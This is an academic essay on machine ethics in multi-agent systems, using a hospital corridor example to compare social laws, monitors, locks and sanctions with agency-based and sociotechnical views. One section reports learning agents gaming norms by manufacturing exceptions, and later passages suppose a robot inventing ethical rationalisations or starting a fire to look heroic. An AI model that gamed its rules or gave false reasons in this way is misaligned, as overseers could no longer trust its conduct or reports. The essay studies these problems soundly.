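The approach assumes that the agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that this assumption may fail when each agent has a different designer, since some designers might find a particular law irrational. Suppose a contractor owns robot B, gets paid per delivery, and has a depot at the end of corridor 2. Taking corridor 1 costs the contractor money on every trip, so the contractor has a reason to break a law that is useful for the hospital.

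### Checking and finding laws with logic

Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition of usefulness covers only whether each robot can reach its destination, which is not enough for the hospital. With no law at all, both robots can cross the wing while blocking the stretcher. The designer therefore also needs to state an objective for the whole system.

Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, in *Social Laws in Alternating Time*, do this with alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents is able to bring about. The formula ⟨⟨*C*⟩⟩*φ* means that the agents in group *C* have strategies that make *φ* true whatever everyone else does. If *C* is empty, *φ* has to come true whatever anybody does. The hospital could write its objective as three formulas:

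- ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ always (a corridor is free)
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually (A has crossed)
- ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ eventually (B has crossed)

Without a law, the robots satisfy the second and third formulas but not the first. If the law forbids all movement, they satisfy only the first. If it forbids corridor 2, they satisfy all three.

Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish three problems. *Effectiveness* is whether a given law achieves the objective, *feasibility* is whether any law would, and *synthesis* is producing a law that does. They show that existing model checkers for the logic can handle all three. Feasibility is NP-complete, so the richer objectives don't make the general problem harder than Shoham and Tennenholtz's. The time needed to check a given law is roughly proportional to the size of the model, but the models get large. Ten robots that can each be in any of a hundred places have 10²⁰ combinations of positions.

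*Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) uses a definition that is even closer to *P*. A norm specifies a set of forbidden *joint* actions for each state of the system. Such a norm can forbid (1,2) without forbidding A to take corridor 1 or B to take corridor 2, so it applies to the system rather than to an individual agent.

They also show that some objectives require norms with memory. In their example, two customers keep requesting service from a producer that can serve only one at a time. A *static* norm always forbids the same actions in the same state. If it forbids serving one of the customers when both are waiting, that customer waits forever. If it forbids neither, the producer might choose the same customer every time. No static norm can therefore guarantee that both are eventually served, but a *dynamic* norm that keeps track of whose turn it is can.

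This extra power makes it harder to decide whether a suitable dynamic norm exists. The problem is *EXPTIME-complete*, so any method that always gives the right answer must take exponential time on some systems. Computer scientists suspect, but have not proved, that the same is true of NP-complete problems. One encouraging implication of the result is that a norm never needs unlimited memory.

### From an ethical principle to a protocol

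The hospital's condition was already about corridors, but most ethical principles are vaguer, and somebody has to translate them into conditions a computer can check. Turilli (2007), in *Ethical protocols design*, proposes a method for doing this in organisations where people and programs work together. He worries that the people follow ethical principles while the programs don't. For example, rules about personal data may bind a bank's staff but have no effect on the software that copies the same data, which makes identity theft easier.

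His method has the following steps:

1. Take an ethical principle and identify the things it concerns, the operations it restricts, and the restriction itself.
2. Turn the restriction into an *ethical requirement*, which applies to every system that contains those things and operations.
3. Turn the requirement into an *ethical protocol*, which specifies the operations of one particular system.
4. Refine the protocol into a program.

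The translation relies on what Turilli calls the *control closure* of an operation, the set of processes whose state determines how the operation goes. When a student sits a written exam, the control closure contains only that student. The control closure of a lecture contains the teacher and all the students, because the students listen and ask questions.

Turilli's worked example is the privacy principle that nobody may use a person's data to extract information without that person's consent. The corresponding requirement is that the data's owner belong to the control closure of every operation that extracts information from it. He also gives a weaker version that covers only relevant information. Under that version, a supermarket could study what its customers buy without asking them, but would need their consent to find out who they are.

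He applies the requirement to three designs for a camera phone:

| Design | What happens when the user presses the button | Control closure | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phone saves a picture | phone, user | No |
| 2 | The phone makes a noise and saves a picture | phone, user | No |
| 3 | The phone contacts a device worn by the subject and saves a picture only if the device allows it | phone, user, subject | Yes |

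In the second design, the phone makes a noise when it takes a picture. According to Turilli, Korea and Japan require this noise, and it seems to protect people's privacy. But the phone takes the picture whatever the subject does, so the subject has to notice the noise and object afterwards.

In the corridor example, under the convention "always take corridor 1", the control closure of A's move contains only A, and the control closure of B's move contains only B. If B follows A's message, the control closure of B's move contains both robots. The proof about lists shows that when the robots move at the same time, the hospital can keep both permitted pairs only if at least one robot's choice depends on the other robot or on something they share.

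Requiring an agent to belong to the control closure of an operation gives that agent a say in it, but the designer must also specify what effect that say has. If B always took the corridor that A *didn't* choose, A would still belong to the control closure of B's move, and the wing would be blocked every time. Similarly, a phone that took pictures only of people who refused would satisfy the requirement as Turilli words it. His third design works because it also specifies which answer permits the picture.

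Turilli's treatment of absolute bans has a related problem. He represents a ban on killing by giving every killing operation an empty control closure, which he treats as a condition that is never true. But he also says that operations with an empty control closure depend only on constants or outside inputs, and nothing prevents those operations from running.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

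Suppose the designer has written a policy but doesn't trust the agents to follow it. A *monitor* is a program that watches a run as it unfolds and intervenes. Which policies it can enforce depends on a distinction between two kinds:

- A policy is a *safety property* if every run that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach. "One corridor is free at every crossing" is a safety property. Once the robots have blocked the wing at 9:04, no later good behaviour changes that.
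- A policy is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning of a run could still continue in a way that satisfies it. "Every delivery eventually arrives" is a liveness property. However late a parcel is, it could still arrive tomorrow.

Bowen Alpern and the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every policy on runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor that can do nothing but halt a run can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide based on what has happened so far. Halting a run rules out every way it might have continued, so the monitor should do this only if all of them would break the policy. That is never the case with a liveness property, because some continuation could always satisfy it. For example, a late parcel might still arrive, so the monitor shouldn't stop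 the robots, but if it never stops them, the parcel may never arrive.

A monitor that can insert its own actions could do more, such as sending a porter to fetch the parcel. Operators can also replace "eventually" with a deadline. "Every delivery arrives within 20 minutes" is a safety property, because once a delivery is late, nothing can undo the breach. The deadline makes a breach easy to detect, but a monitor that can only halt the robots still can't prevent it, because halting them doesn't deliver the parcel.

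Even for the hospital's original policy, the monitor has to act before both robots enter the corridors. If it halts them once A is in corridor 1 and B is in corridor 2, they still block the wing. It therefore needs information about where each robot is about to go, so that it can stop one of them at the door.

Some policies apply to a set of runs rather than to a single run. Suppose the hospital wants its robots to treat two wards fairly, so that a request from one ward waits just as long as it would have if it had come from the other, with everything else the same. A log of Tuesday's deliveries can't confirm this, because it records only what happened that day. Michael Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperties* for such policies. An ordinary policy on runs is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if every run it can produce belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set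 of *sets* of runs, so it applies to all the system's possible runs taken together.

| Policy | Kind | What reveals a breach | Can a monitor that only halts runs enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corridor is free at every crossing | Safety | The log up to the breach | Yes, if it can stop a robot at the door |
| Every delivery arrives within 20 minutes | Safety | The log after 20 minutes | No, it can only detect a breach |
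| Every delivery eventually arrives | Liveness | No finite log | No |
| Swapping the wards would not change the wait | Hyperproperty | A comparison of two runs | No |

This weakens the argument that standards for joint behaviour are good because people with suitable records can check them. Records are enough to check the free-corridor policy. To check the fairness policy, the hospital would have to examine the robots' programs or simulate the same day twice, swapping the wards the second time. Records of many similar requests would provide some evidence, but it wouldn't be conclusive. Many principles that people care about, including equal treatment, are more like the fairness policy than the free-corridor policy.

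### What a monitor needs to see

A monitor can enforce *P* exactly only if it can distinguish every permitted joint action from every forbidden one. If the hospital has a sensor on A but not on B, the monitor, like the inspector with only A's log, can't tell harmless crossings from breaches. It has to stop all crossings if it must prevent every breach, and allow them all if it must never stop a harmless one.

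Partial information is more useful with three robots. Suppose the monitor sees A and B but not the third robot, C. Whenever A and B choose different corridors, the wing is blocked wherever C is, so the monitor can identify four of the six forbidden joint actions with certainty. The other two, (1,1,2) and (2,2,1), look the same as the two permitted ones, so it can never confirm that the robots are keeping to the policy.

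In an open network, there may be no one who can see everything. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a vaccination programme in which software agents act for patients, clinics and vaccine stores in different countries. Vaccines spoil soon after they thaw, so the programme should match patients and doses without waste, which is a condition on the joint behaviour of all the agents. But the data about who is available is held in many places, and for privacy reasons nobody is allowed to collect it centrally. Each country also has its own eligibility rules, which may change often.

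The agents have a similar problem, because a newcomer may not know which norms are in force. Huang and colleagues ask whether it could learn them by taking part for a while. They found that a computer can quickly check whether a newcomer is certain to learn the norms however it behaves. Checking whether it could learn them by choosing the right actions is much harder, as far as anyone knows, because that problem is *PSPACE-complete*.

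### Regimentation and sanctions

Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, whereas sanctions leave it possible but impose a penalty if someone detects it. Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, use this difference to distinguish policies from norms. In most multi-agent systems, they say, designers fix the norms in advance or agents learn and adopt them, and incentives and sanctions enforce them. In their system, KAoS, by contrast, people with the authority to do so can change a policy while the agents are running, and the policy applies even to agents that haven't agreed to it and may not know about it. Where possible, KAoS also blocks forbidden actions before they happen, which gives some protection against faulty and malicious agents.

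KAoS policies authorise or forbid an action, or impose or waive an obligation. One example concerns a flying robot that NASA was developing to help astronauts. The robot must signal for some seconds before it moves more than a certain distance, and KAoS forbids the move until it has done so. This is a "policy" in yet another sense, since it governs what one robot may do. Feltovich and colleagues also allow for obligations that several agents must fulfil jointly, but their worked examples all concern the one robot.

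The hospital could regiment its policy with locks. When a robot enters one corridor, the door to the other locks until the robot has left. This permits both (1,1) and (2,2), since the first robot to arrive effectively chooses for both. The robots don't need to communicate or even know that the policy exists. The locks can do this because they respond to where all the robots are, which a fixed list for each robot can't do.

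Regimentation is better at stopping actions than at producing them. A lock can keep B out of corridor 2, but it can't make B deliver a parcel. Regimentation also works badly when the designer has overlooked something. If corridor 1 fills with smoke while A is inside, the lock on corridor 2 will keep out a robot carrying a defibrillator. Human staff with a rule against using corridor 2 would break it. Turilli notes that people can act against an ethical principle and face the consequences, whereas his protocols prevent a program from carrying out a forbidden operation. He therefore thinks designers should consider carefully which principles to build into programs and which to leave to people's good will. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi doubts more generally whether anyone can design social order in advance.

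Sanctions still let an agent break the policy in an emergency, but they only work on agents that respond to costs. Suppose taking corridor 2 saves robot B's owner £1 per trip. The hospital catches one breach in four, so the fine has to exceed £4 before the owner saves money by obeying. If B is a simple program with a fixed timetable, no fine will change what it does, although a fine might persuade its owner to rewrite the timetable.

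When A takes corridor 1 and B takes corridor 2, neither move is wrong by itself, so it isn't obvious which robot's owner should pay. Huang and colleagues define norms that make forbidden joint actions impossible, but they also describe an extension that would instead assign a cost to every agent for each joint action. The hospital could then fine both owners whenever the wing is blocked. Both would have a reason to choose the same corridor, but the fines wouldn't establish which one. Well-meaning owners who can't communicate might keep paying fines for a long time, so the hospital would still need a convention or a way for the robots to exchange messages.

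### Run-time rules for agents that learn

Agents that learn may also get around the rules in ways their designers never considered. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies an agent that learns from rewards while being supervised by advisors who represent different stakeholders. The advisors exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, since a norm may have exceptions, and those exceptions may have exceptions of their own. The agent learns to do its task while taking account of their judgement. One test environment involves a taxi, with norms against speeding and against stopping on the road.

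While developing this system, Alcaraz identified a problem that he calls *norm avoidance*. An agent may learn to game its norms, much as learning agents sometimes collect rewards without doing what the designer wanted. In some of his test cases, the agent creates the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. If the hospital let robots use the second corridor when carrying urgent medicine, for instance, a robot that learns from rewards might keep a box of it on board all day. It would never break the rule, but the wing would be blocked as often as before.

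Alcaraz's advisors represent several stakeholders, but the norms they apply govern a single agent. To extend the method to a group, each robot's advisors would need to know what the other robots were doing, or they would face the same problem as the inspector who has only A's log. The designer would also have to decide how to divide the penalty for a blocked wing among robots that are all still learning. A group might also find ways to avoid a norm that a single agent couldn't. For example, if the exception for urgent medicine applied whenever *any* robot in the wing was carrying some, one robot carrying medicine would exempt all the others.

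## The agency position: why right conduct needs an agent that responds to reasons

The robot that games its norms carries urgent medicine all day just to use the second corridor. A porter who did the same would know that this was cheating, because porters understand that the exception exists for patients who can't wait. Defenders of the agency position think that ethical conduct depends on such understanding, and that locks, fines and run-time rules can only imitate its results. Some require only that an agent respond to reasons, meaning that it can recognise what counts for or against an action and act accordingly, while others also require free will.

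### Hooker and Kim on autonomy

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without human control, and California's law on self-driving vehicles uses the word in the same way. Ethics then looks like a constraint from outside, which a more autonomous machine is better able to ignore. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, call this mere independence. They compare it to a child who says that 2 + 2 = 5 and insists that this is his autonomous choice. In their view, which they take from Kant and his successors, an autonomous choice must have a rational basis. They argue as follows:

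1. An action is autonomous when the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Therefore an autonomous action can't be unethical.

Step 1 also provides their test for agency. Behaviour counts as an action if people can reasonably explain it in two ways, by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito bite or a hiccup has only the first kind of explanation, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), a version that Hooker wrote alone, gives the example of a household robot that neglects the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic told it to avoid water. If the owner can routinely deal with the robot in this way, it is reasonable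 to regard the robot as an agent, even if it has no feelings and the owner knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

The hospital robots fail this test. A robot on a fixed timetable is in corridor 1 because of the timetable, and it has no reasons of its own. Replacing the timetable with a neural network wouldn't be enough. Hooker and Kim regard the network's output as a cause of the robot's behaviour, not a reason for it, so the robot would also have to produce reasons that somebody could test.

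The main test is their *generalization principle*, which requires an agent to be rational in believing that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Lying because deceiving people is convenient fails the test. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer achieve its purpose. The office workers who lied to the Nazi police about where Anne Frank was hiding pass the test. They wanted to avoid giving her away, and lying would still achieve that even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

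Hooker and Kim also adopt the principle of respect for autonomy, which protects other agents' plans. Hooker noticed that this doesn't cover a person who throws a bomb into a crowd without knowing whom it will hit, so he proposed a joint version. It forbids a plan that conflicts with other agents' ethical plans taken together, provided that those plans are compatible. If B plans to take corridor 2 and the staff plan to push a stretcher through corridor 1, their plans are compatible, and the joint principle would forbid A from taking corridor 1. But if A doesn't know about both plans, the principle permits the move that blocks the wing.

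The weakest part of the argument is the move from explaining an action to generalising it. A detective who learns that a thief took a phone to sell it has explained the theft, whether or not the thief's reasons could work for everyone. Hooker and Kim say that reasons need only be coherent, not good, but their test of coherence requires much more than the detective's explanation does. They think that anyone who acts for a reason thereby endorses the same action for everyone with that reason. People who aren't already Kantians may well deny this. Hooker and Kim's view also implies that the thief, whose reasons fail the test, hasn't acted at all.

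Defenders of the agency position can hold that an agent must respond to reasons to act ethically, while admitting that an agent may respond to reasons and still behave badly.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agency

In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) revise one part of Moor's classification of ethical agents. In their account, a machine is an implicit ethical agent if it meets people's ethical expectations because it cannot violate them, so its autonomy plays no part in its compliance. An explicit ethical agent judges for itself whether an action is acceptable, and people rely on that judgement.

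A program that receives a table of utilities and picks the highest number is only an implicit agent, although it looks like a utilitarian. A person who tries to apply utilitarian principles and always gets the sums wrong is an explicit one. Moor drew the distinction by looking at how the machine reasons internally, but Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that regulators can't do this with complex, opaque systems. They propose two conditions that an outside observer can apply:

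- Some theory of which actions are ethical predicts the machine's behaviour better than any other known theory.
- Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and stairs. If a proof shows that the cleaner can never push the toddler down the stairs, it is an implicit agent. If it can't reason about toddlers, the manufacturer should sell it for use under supervision. An explicit agent would generally avoid pushing the toddler because it considers the consequences, but no one could promise that it never would.

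They also give a formal version. Let *X* be the machine's options in some situation, *G* the options that people's ethical standard permits, *S* the options that the machine treats as permitted, and *C* the options that would count as a malfunction. Nothing in *G* is a malfunction. An implicit agent meets three conditions:

- everything in *S* is also in *G*;
- everything outside *S* is in *C*;
- the standard treats all the options in *S* as ethically equivalent.

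An explicit agent meets three different ones:

- if it permits an option, it permits every option that the standard treats as equivalent;
- it never treats a permitted option and a forbidden one as equivalent;
- at least one option is outside both *G* and *C*, so the machine can do wrong without being broken.

No machine can be both an implicit and an explicit agent in the same situation. For an implicit agent, every option outside *G* is also outside *S*, and therefore in *C*. So all its wrong actions are malfunctions, which the last condition for explicit agents rules out.

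The locks on the corridor doors make the robots implicit agents at most. If the robots ever block the wing, a lock has failed and the hospital calls an engineer. If they were explicit agents, the hospital might first ask them why. Under the policy position, implicit agency is enough. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues agree that relying on implicit agency would make the law simpler, because existing rules on defective products would cover every machine. But they think it would require drastic regulation, including tight limits on machine learning, and that today's systems are probably too complex for people to rely on implicit agency alone.

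The second condition set by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues conflicts with Hooker's account. Hooker's household robot can be completely predictable and still be an agent, whereas they would classify a machine with guaranteed good behaviour as implicit. If Hooker is right, the hospital could in principle have both robots that respond to reasons and a proof that they will never block the wing; otherwise, it has to choose between them.

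### A fire in the wing

Suppose smoke is spreading from a storeroom between the corridors. Patients are trapped in rooms along both, and each robot is carrying oxygen masks. The robots should split up, so the right joint actions are (1,2) and (2,1), the ones the hospital's policy forbids. If the robots follow the policy, half the patients get no masks.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that most important norms are too vague and context-dependent to be much use without someone to interpret them. For example, people would expect a safe self-driving car to break a traffic rule if this greatly reduced the risk of a serious accident. A finite policy written in advance can't list every such case, so the agents that apply it must be able to work out its purpose.

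The hospital could add an exception under which the permitted pairs are (1,2) and (2,1) when the fire alarm sounds. This would still be a policy on joint behaviour. But the alarm may be a drill, the fire may be two floors away, or the smoke may not have reached a detector yet. The hospital can add exceptions for these cases too, and each new exception will have gaps of its own.

A defender of policies could instead write a broader policy, such as "no patient comes to avoidable harm". That covers the fire and the stretcher, but no simple monitor could enforce it, because somebody has to work out which pair of moves avoids harm.

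A better reply is that the interpreter could be a person. The hospital could give the duty nurse a button that suspends the policy and sends the robots down different corridors. The system would then contain an agent that responds to reasons, but A and B could stay as simple as before. This works if the nurse has enough time and can see what is happening. It wouldn't work for programs that complete thousands of trades before anyone looks at a screen, so the argument for putting judgement into those agents is much stronger.

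Judgement also leads to errors. Suppose one crossing in 100,000 takes place during a fire, and a robot with discretion wrongly detects an emergency on one crossing in 1,000. It will break the policy without cause about 100 times for every fire. That might still be worthwhile, because most blocked crossings delay nobody and a fire can kill, but the hospital would need to know the actual rates to decide.

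The fire shows that a written policy can be wrong, but it isn't evidence against judging joint behaviour. The nurse who splits up the robots is comparing pairs of moves, because sending A down corridor 1 is a good decision only if B goes down corridor 2.

### Conforming to a rule and acting for its reason

Suppose there is never a fire. A robot takes corridor 1 because of its timetable, and a porter takes corridor 1 to leave room for a stretcher. Both conform to the policy, but only the porter acts for the reason behind it. Both get the same verdict under the policy, and agency theorists regard ignoring this difference as a serious omission.

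One of Hooker and Kim's examples suggests why the reason might matter in practice. The designer of a self-driving ambulance wants patients to arrive faster, so he writes many narrow instructions to use the siren for journeys that aren't emergencies, each covering one pair of places at one time of day. Each instruction would pass the generalization test on its own, because other drivers would hardly notice if everyone followed it. But the designer's real reason covers all the journeys. If every ambulance acted on that reason, drivers would ignore sirens and patients would arrive no faster. Hooker and Kim conclude that the test must apply to the true reason, stated in full generality.

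The policy theorist has a good answer to this. A city could limit the proportion of non-emergency siren journeys across all its ambulances, which would catch the abuse without examining anyone's reasons. Hooker and Kim come close to this when they discuss an ambulance controlled by a neural network. They say the designer must investigate what would happen if all ambulances followed the network's output, which amounts to studying their joint behaviour.

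Motives also matter because they affect what an agent will do in circumstances nobody has seen yet. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White imagines a cleaning robot that stops sweeping to rescue a neighbour's cat from a burning house. If it does this out of concern for the cat, people have grounds for calling it a moral agent. Until there is a fire, though, it may look exactly like a robot that would keep sweeping during one.

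The policy position can deal with part of this problem, because the hospital can require good behaviour in a fire and test for it in a simulation. But its engineers can simulate only the situations they have thought of. In other situations, the hospital has to rely on the robots understanding why the rules exist, so the practical case for acting on reasons depends on the argument about unforeseen cases. A policy also can't determine whether the porter deserves more credit than the robot, but defenders of the policy position can accept that.

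It would also be hard to discover a robot's reasons. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues point out that different ethical theories can recommend the same action on different grounds, and that any finite set of observations fits many theories. A machine skilled at rationalising could give a good ethical reason for almost anything it did, even if that reason had no influence on its behaviour. This is a problem for Hooker's test, because the household robot could have made up the story about rust after skipping the dishes. White adds that a cunning robot might start the fire itself to look like a hero.

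### Order in an open system

So far, the hospital has owned or admitted every robot in the wing. Now suppose couriers' robots arrive every day with unknown software, and visitors and porters use the same corridors. Castelfranchi's doubt about designing social order in advance applies to systems like this. He thinks rigid rules and security devices are not enough, and that much of a society's order comes from its members watching, correcting and adjusting to each other. For example, porters might learn to wave a courier's robot back when they hear a stretcher coming, although no policy requires it.

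Dyrkolbotn and colleagues note that legislators and the public already have open-ended ethical expectations of how whole networks of people and programs behave on the social web. These expectations concern joint behaviour, as the policy position recommends. But to Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, meeting them seems to require explicit ethical agency in the individual participants, including the artificial ones.

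This is a strong objection to relying entirely on a fixed design, but a weaker one to having a policy at all. The hospital could keep its locks without relying on them entirely. Order that arises among agents can also be bad, as when sellers learn to keep prices high without ever agreeing to. To criticise that arrangement, people need a standard for what the sellers do together, and a policy can provide one even if nobody can enforce it in advance.

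Mutual correction also doesn't always need agents that respond to reasons. A learning program that loses time whenever a porter sends it back from a corridor may start to avoid that corridor simply because of the delay. Castelfranchi's argument therefore supports requiring that agents be able to adapt to each other, which is much less than Hooker and Kim require.

### Tonkens's dilemma and White's answer

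None of the arguments so far depends on free will. An interpreter has to recognise that a fire changes what the robots should do, but earlier causes could have made that recognition inevitable. Hooker and Kim accept that brain scans can detect activity a few seconds before a person decides to move a finger. They say this is compatible with agency, because the person may also have reasons that explain the movement. They admit that their view may not fully resolve the problem of freedom and determinism, but think it resolves enough for ethics.

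In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) distinguishes *mechanistic* agency, the capacity to take in information and act on it, from *volitional* agency, which involves making decisions according to one's own desires. Dai argues that AI systems can't be ethical agents in the volitional sense.

Stricter Kantians want a moral agent to be both rational and free, and Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that this puts machine ethics in a dilemma. As White presents it, engineers who try to build a Kantian moral agent either fail or succeed. If they fail, the machine isn't autonomous and will always need human direction. If they succeed, they have violated Kant's ethics by building it:

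- They have treated the machine merely as a means, because all their reasons for building it serve human ends.
- They have been hypocritical, because they expect it to follow rules that forbid its creation.

Tonkens adds that a machine that understood the moral law would find its own existence abhorrent. He also doubts that machine ethicists want to give machines the rights of full moral agents, or to build machines that are free to act immorally. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* makes a similar argument about freedom. According to Kant, the moral law can appear to an agent as an *ought* only if the agent could do otherwise. A genuine moral robot would therefore have to be able to act immorally, and the paper concludes that people can't morally want such a robot.

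White replies that Tonkens leaves out conscience, which White places at the centre of Kant's theory. He thinks engineers don't violate the moral law if they build the machine in good conscience and let it live as an end in itself. He also relies on Kant's *kingdom of ends*, an ideal community whose members make laws for everyone, including themselves, and treat each other as ends. Nothing in this ideal excludes a machine that adopts it as its purpose. Following an argument that Laszlo Versenyi published in 1974, White adds that if people can create moral agents, it would be wrong to neglect that gift, so building them might be a duty.

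White's answer is plausible for a machine that somebody builds and then sets free, but it doesn't help a hospital that buys two robots to deliver meals and wants them to keep doing so. White also accepts that such agents would have rights, and he agrees with Versenyi that nobody could make them perfectly safe. So he answers the charge that creating them must be immoral, but not the practical worry that their owners want obedient and reliable machines.

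The dilemma's two worries rest on different assumptions. The worry about machines that can act immorally concerns freedom, while the worry about using them merely as means can arise for any agent that acts on reasons. Hooker accepts a version of the second worry, saying that the owner of an autonomous household robot may not throw it away just because a newer model is available. The policy position avoids both worries because its standard applies equally well to robots that aren't agents, which the hospital may scrap whenever it likes.

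### Designed motives and manipulation

Another argument starts from the origin of a machine's motives. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, holds that a morally responsible agent must control its actions, intend them, and know what harm they may cause. He thinks a suitably built machine could meet the last two conditions. He doesn't require consciousness, since people hold companies responsible, which aren't conscious, and excuse young children, who are.

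Courtenage argues that a machine isn't responsible for its choices because its designers control how it makes them. In Courtenage's example, X wants Y to harm Z. If X secretly blocks every option that wouldn't harm Z, Y may still be responsible, because Y may genuinely want to do what remains. But if X implants the beliefs and desires that make Y choose to harm Z, Y isn't responsible, even though the choice feels free. Courtenage holds that a machine is always in the second situation, because its designers gave it the goals and values from which it chooses, for purposes of their own.

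Courtenage rejects two replies to this argument. The first is Floridi and Sanders's appeal to non-determinism. He answers that the designers also decided that the machine should follow a random result. The second is that a machine might rewrite its own program. He answers that it would choose the changes using values from the original design, so the manipulation would carry over to each new version.

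Hooker disagrees that implanted motives make an agent less autonomous. Engineers may give a machine whatever personality and goals they like, he says, provided that it acts on coherent reasons, because nature and society do the same to people. In Courtenage's manipulation case, X replaced or distorted desires that Y already had, whereas a designed machine had no earlier desires to override. In this respect design looks more like upbringing. But parents don't usually choose a child's values to make the child useful to a customer, and Courtenage can argue that choosing a machine's values for that purpose is relevantly similar to manipulation. Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently weak design, such as a general instruction to learn how to make people happy, might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, but he doesn't say how weak the design must be.

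Unlike the argument from the fire, this one depends on free will, and its conclusion is about responsibility. Suppose a manipulator has secretly made a nurse care intensely about keeping the corridors clear. She may not deserve praise for caring, but she can still correctly judge that a fire changes what the robots should do. So even if Courtenage is right about machines, a designed robot could interpret a policy well. His argument casts doubt only on whether anyone could blame the robot for interpreting the policy badly.

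Courtenage makes an exception for organisations. A company is also designed, but its decisions depend partly on human members whose wills its founders didn't create, and those members can change its aims. On this view, a well-organised team of porters and robots could be responsible for a blocked wing, while two robots alone could not, even if the log shows the same two moves.

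## The sociotechnical position: norms for which someone answers

A patient stuck on a stretcher will want somebody to explain why the wing is blocked, whether porters or robots blocked it. The computer scientists Amit Chopra and Munindar Singh build their account of ethics around such demands. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh 2018) criticizes researchers for concentrating on *ethics in the small*, the decisions of single agents, and especially dilemmas in which every option is bad. The paper points out that driving schools ignore grand dilemmas and teach mundane rules, such as not using a phone at the wheel.

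*Ethics in the large* concerns the whole sociotechnical system: people and organisations (which Chopra and Singh call *principals*), the programs that act for them, the technical infrastructure, and the norms that connect the principals. Chopra and Singh want to know whether the system itself is ethical. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, and so is letting them starve. Chopra and Singh find fault with the society that left him only those two options, and pass no judgement on Valjean himself.

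### Norms between parties

Their main example is an imaginary system of driverless cars, whose stakeholders include owners, passengers, manufacturers, garages, insurers and regulators. The stakeholders discuss what they value and then write norms, most of which connect one party to another:

- The owner authorises the manufacturer to apply software updates, and the manufacturer commits to applying every update that the regulator mandates.
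- The regulator prohibits the owner from driving a car that nobody has certified as roadworthy.
- The manufacturer commits to installing a device that disables the car if someone drives it for more than an hour without certification.
- The regulator gives the owner the power to override that device by declaring an emergency.

The device is a form of regimentation, like the locks on the hospital's corridor doors. The override leaves room for a case the designers didn't foresee, and the regulator can later ask the owner what the emergency was. With a similar override on the hospital's locks, any member of staff could open the second corridor by declaring an emergency, but would have to explain the decision to the safety officer afterwards.

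A list of norms will still miss some harms. Chopra and Singh imagine a manufacturer that listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. This breaks no norm on the list, but it harms the passengers' privacy. They therefore define an ethical system by its outcomes, meaning the events that have occurred. People choose a set of values, and the system counts as ethical at a given moment exactly when its outcomes align with those values. The same system can be ethical by one set of values and unethical by another. When the outcomes no longer align with the values, the stakeholders should rewrite the norms, which Chopra and Singh call governance.

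The definition doesn't specify what it takes for outcomes to "align" with values. It is also in tension with another of their claims, that a system's norms are its ethics for all practical purposes. The manufacturer that listens to passengers complies with the system's ethics in this practical sense but makes the system less ethical under the definition. The two claims are compatible if they have different uses. Agents need norms to decide what to do now, while stakeholders need a standard for outcomes to judge whether those norms are good.

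### Ethical postures for agents and for systems

Singh and three other researchers later turned this view into a research programme in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020). They want to judge ethics at two levels. An *individual ethical posture* is how an agent responds to the preferences of people its actions affect. A *systemic ethical posture* is how the system's specification treats the preferences of all its stakeholders. For example, an egalitarian posture minimises disparity between stakeholders, while a utilitarian posture maximises their total welfare.

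The hospital needs a systemic posture to choose between rules that its policy treats as equally good. Suppose that under the rule "always take corridor 1", patients in the east ward wait 4 minutes for a delivery and patients in the west ward wait 10. If both robots switch corridors every other day, the average wait is 8 minutes in each ward. Both rules keep a corridor free. If the wards are the same size and welfare depends only on waiting, a utilitarian hospital prefers the first rule, because the average over all patients is 7 minutes instead of 8. An egalitarian hospital prefers the second, because the average wait is the same in both wards.

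The individual posture covers choices that the norms leave open. Robot B, carrying lunch, might let robot A go first because A is carrying blood. One proposal in the programme is an agent that accumulates "guilt" when it acts against others' preferences and considers it before its next decision. This guilt is a computed quantity, so the agent doesn't need to feel anything.

Murukannaiah and colleagues also distinguish principals from other stakeholders. When a hospital transfers a patient, the nurse and the doctor are principals because they make decisions. The patient usually isn't one, but still has an interest in how the system works. The distinction matters for the corridor example because the person with the most at stake isn't one of the agents whose moves the policy covers.

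Murukannaiah and colleagues pose research questions and report no working system, so their paper isn't evidence that anyone can build one. They recognise that autonomous agents may violate any norm, so it isn't obvious what a proof that the system is correct should establish. Shoham and Tennenholtz avoided this serious difficulty by assuming that every agent obeys the social law.

### What the position borrows

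This view takes from the policy position the idea that people can judge a system by what its agents do together. A blocked wing counts against the hospital's system even if every robot followed its norms. The view also draws on the agency position, in which agents can break a rule when they see a reason to and are asked for that reason.

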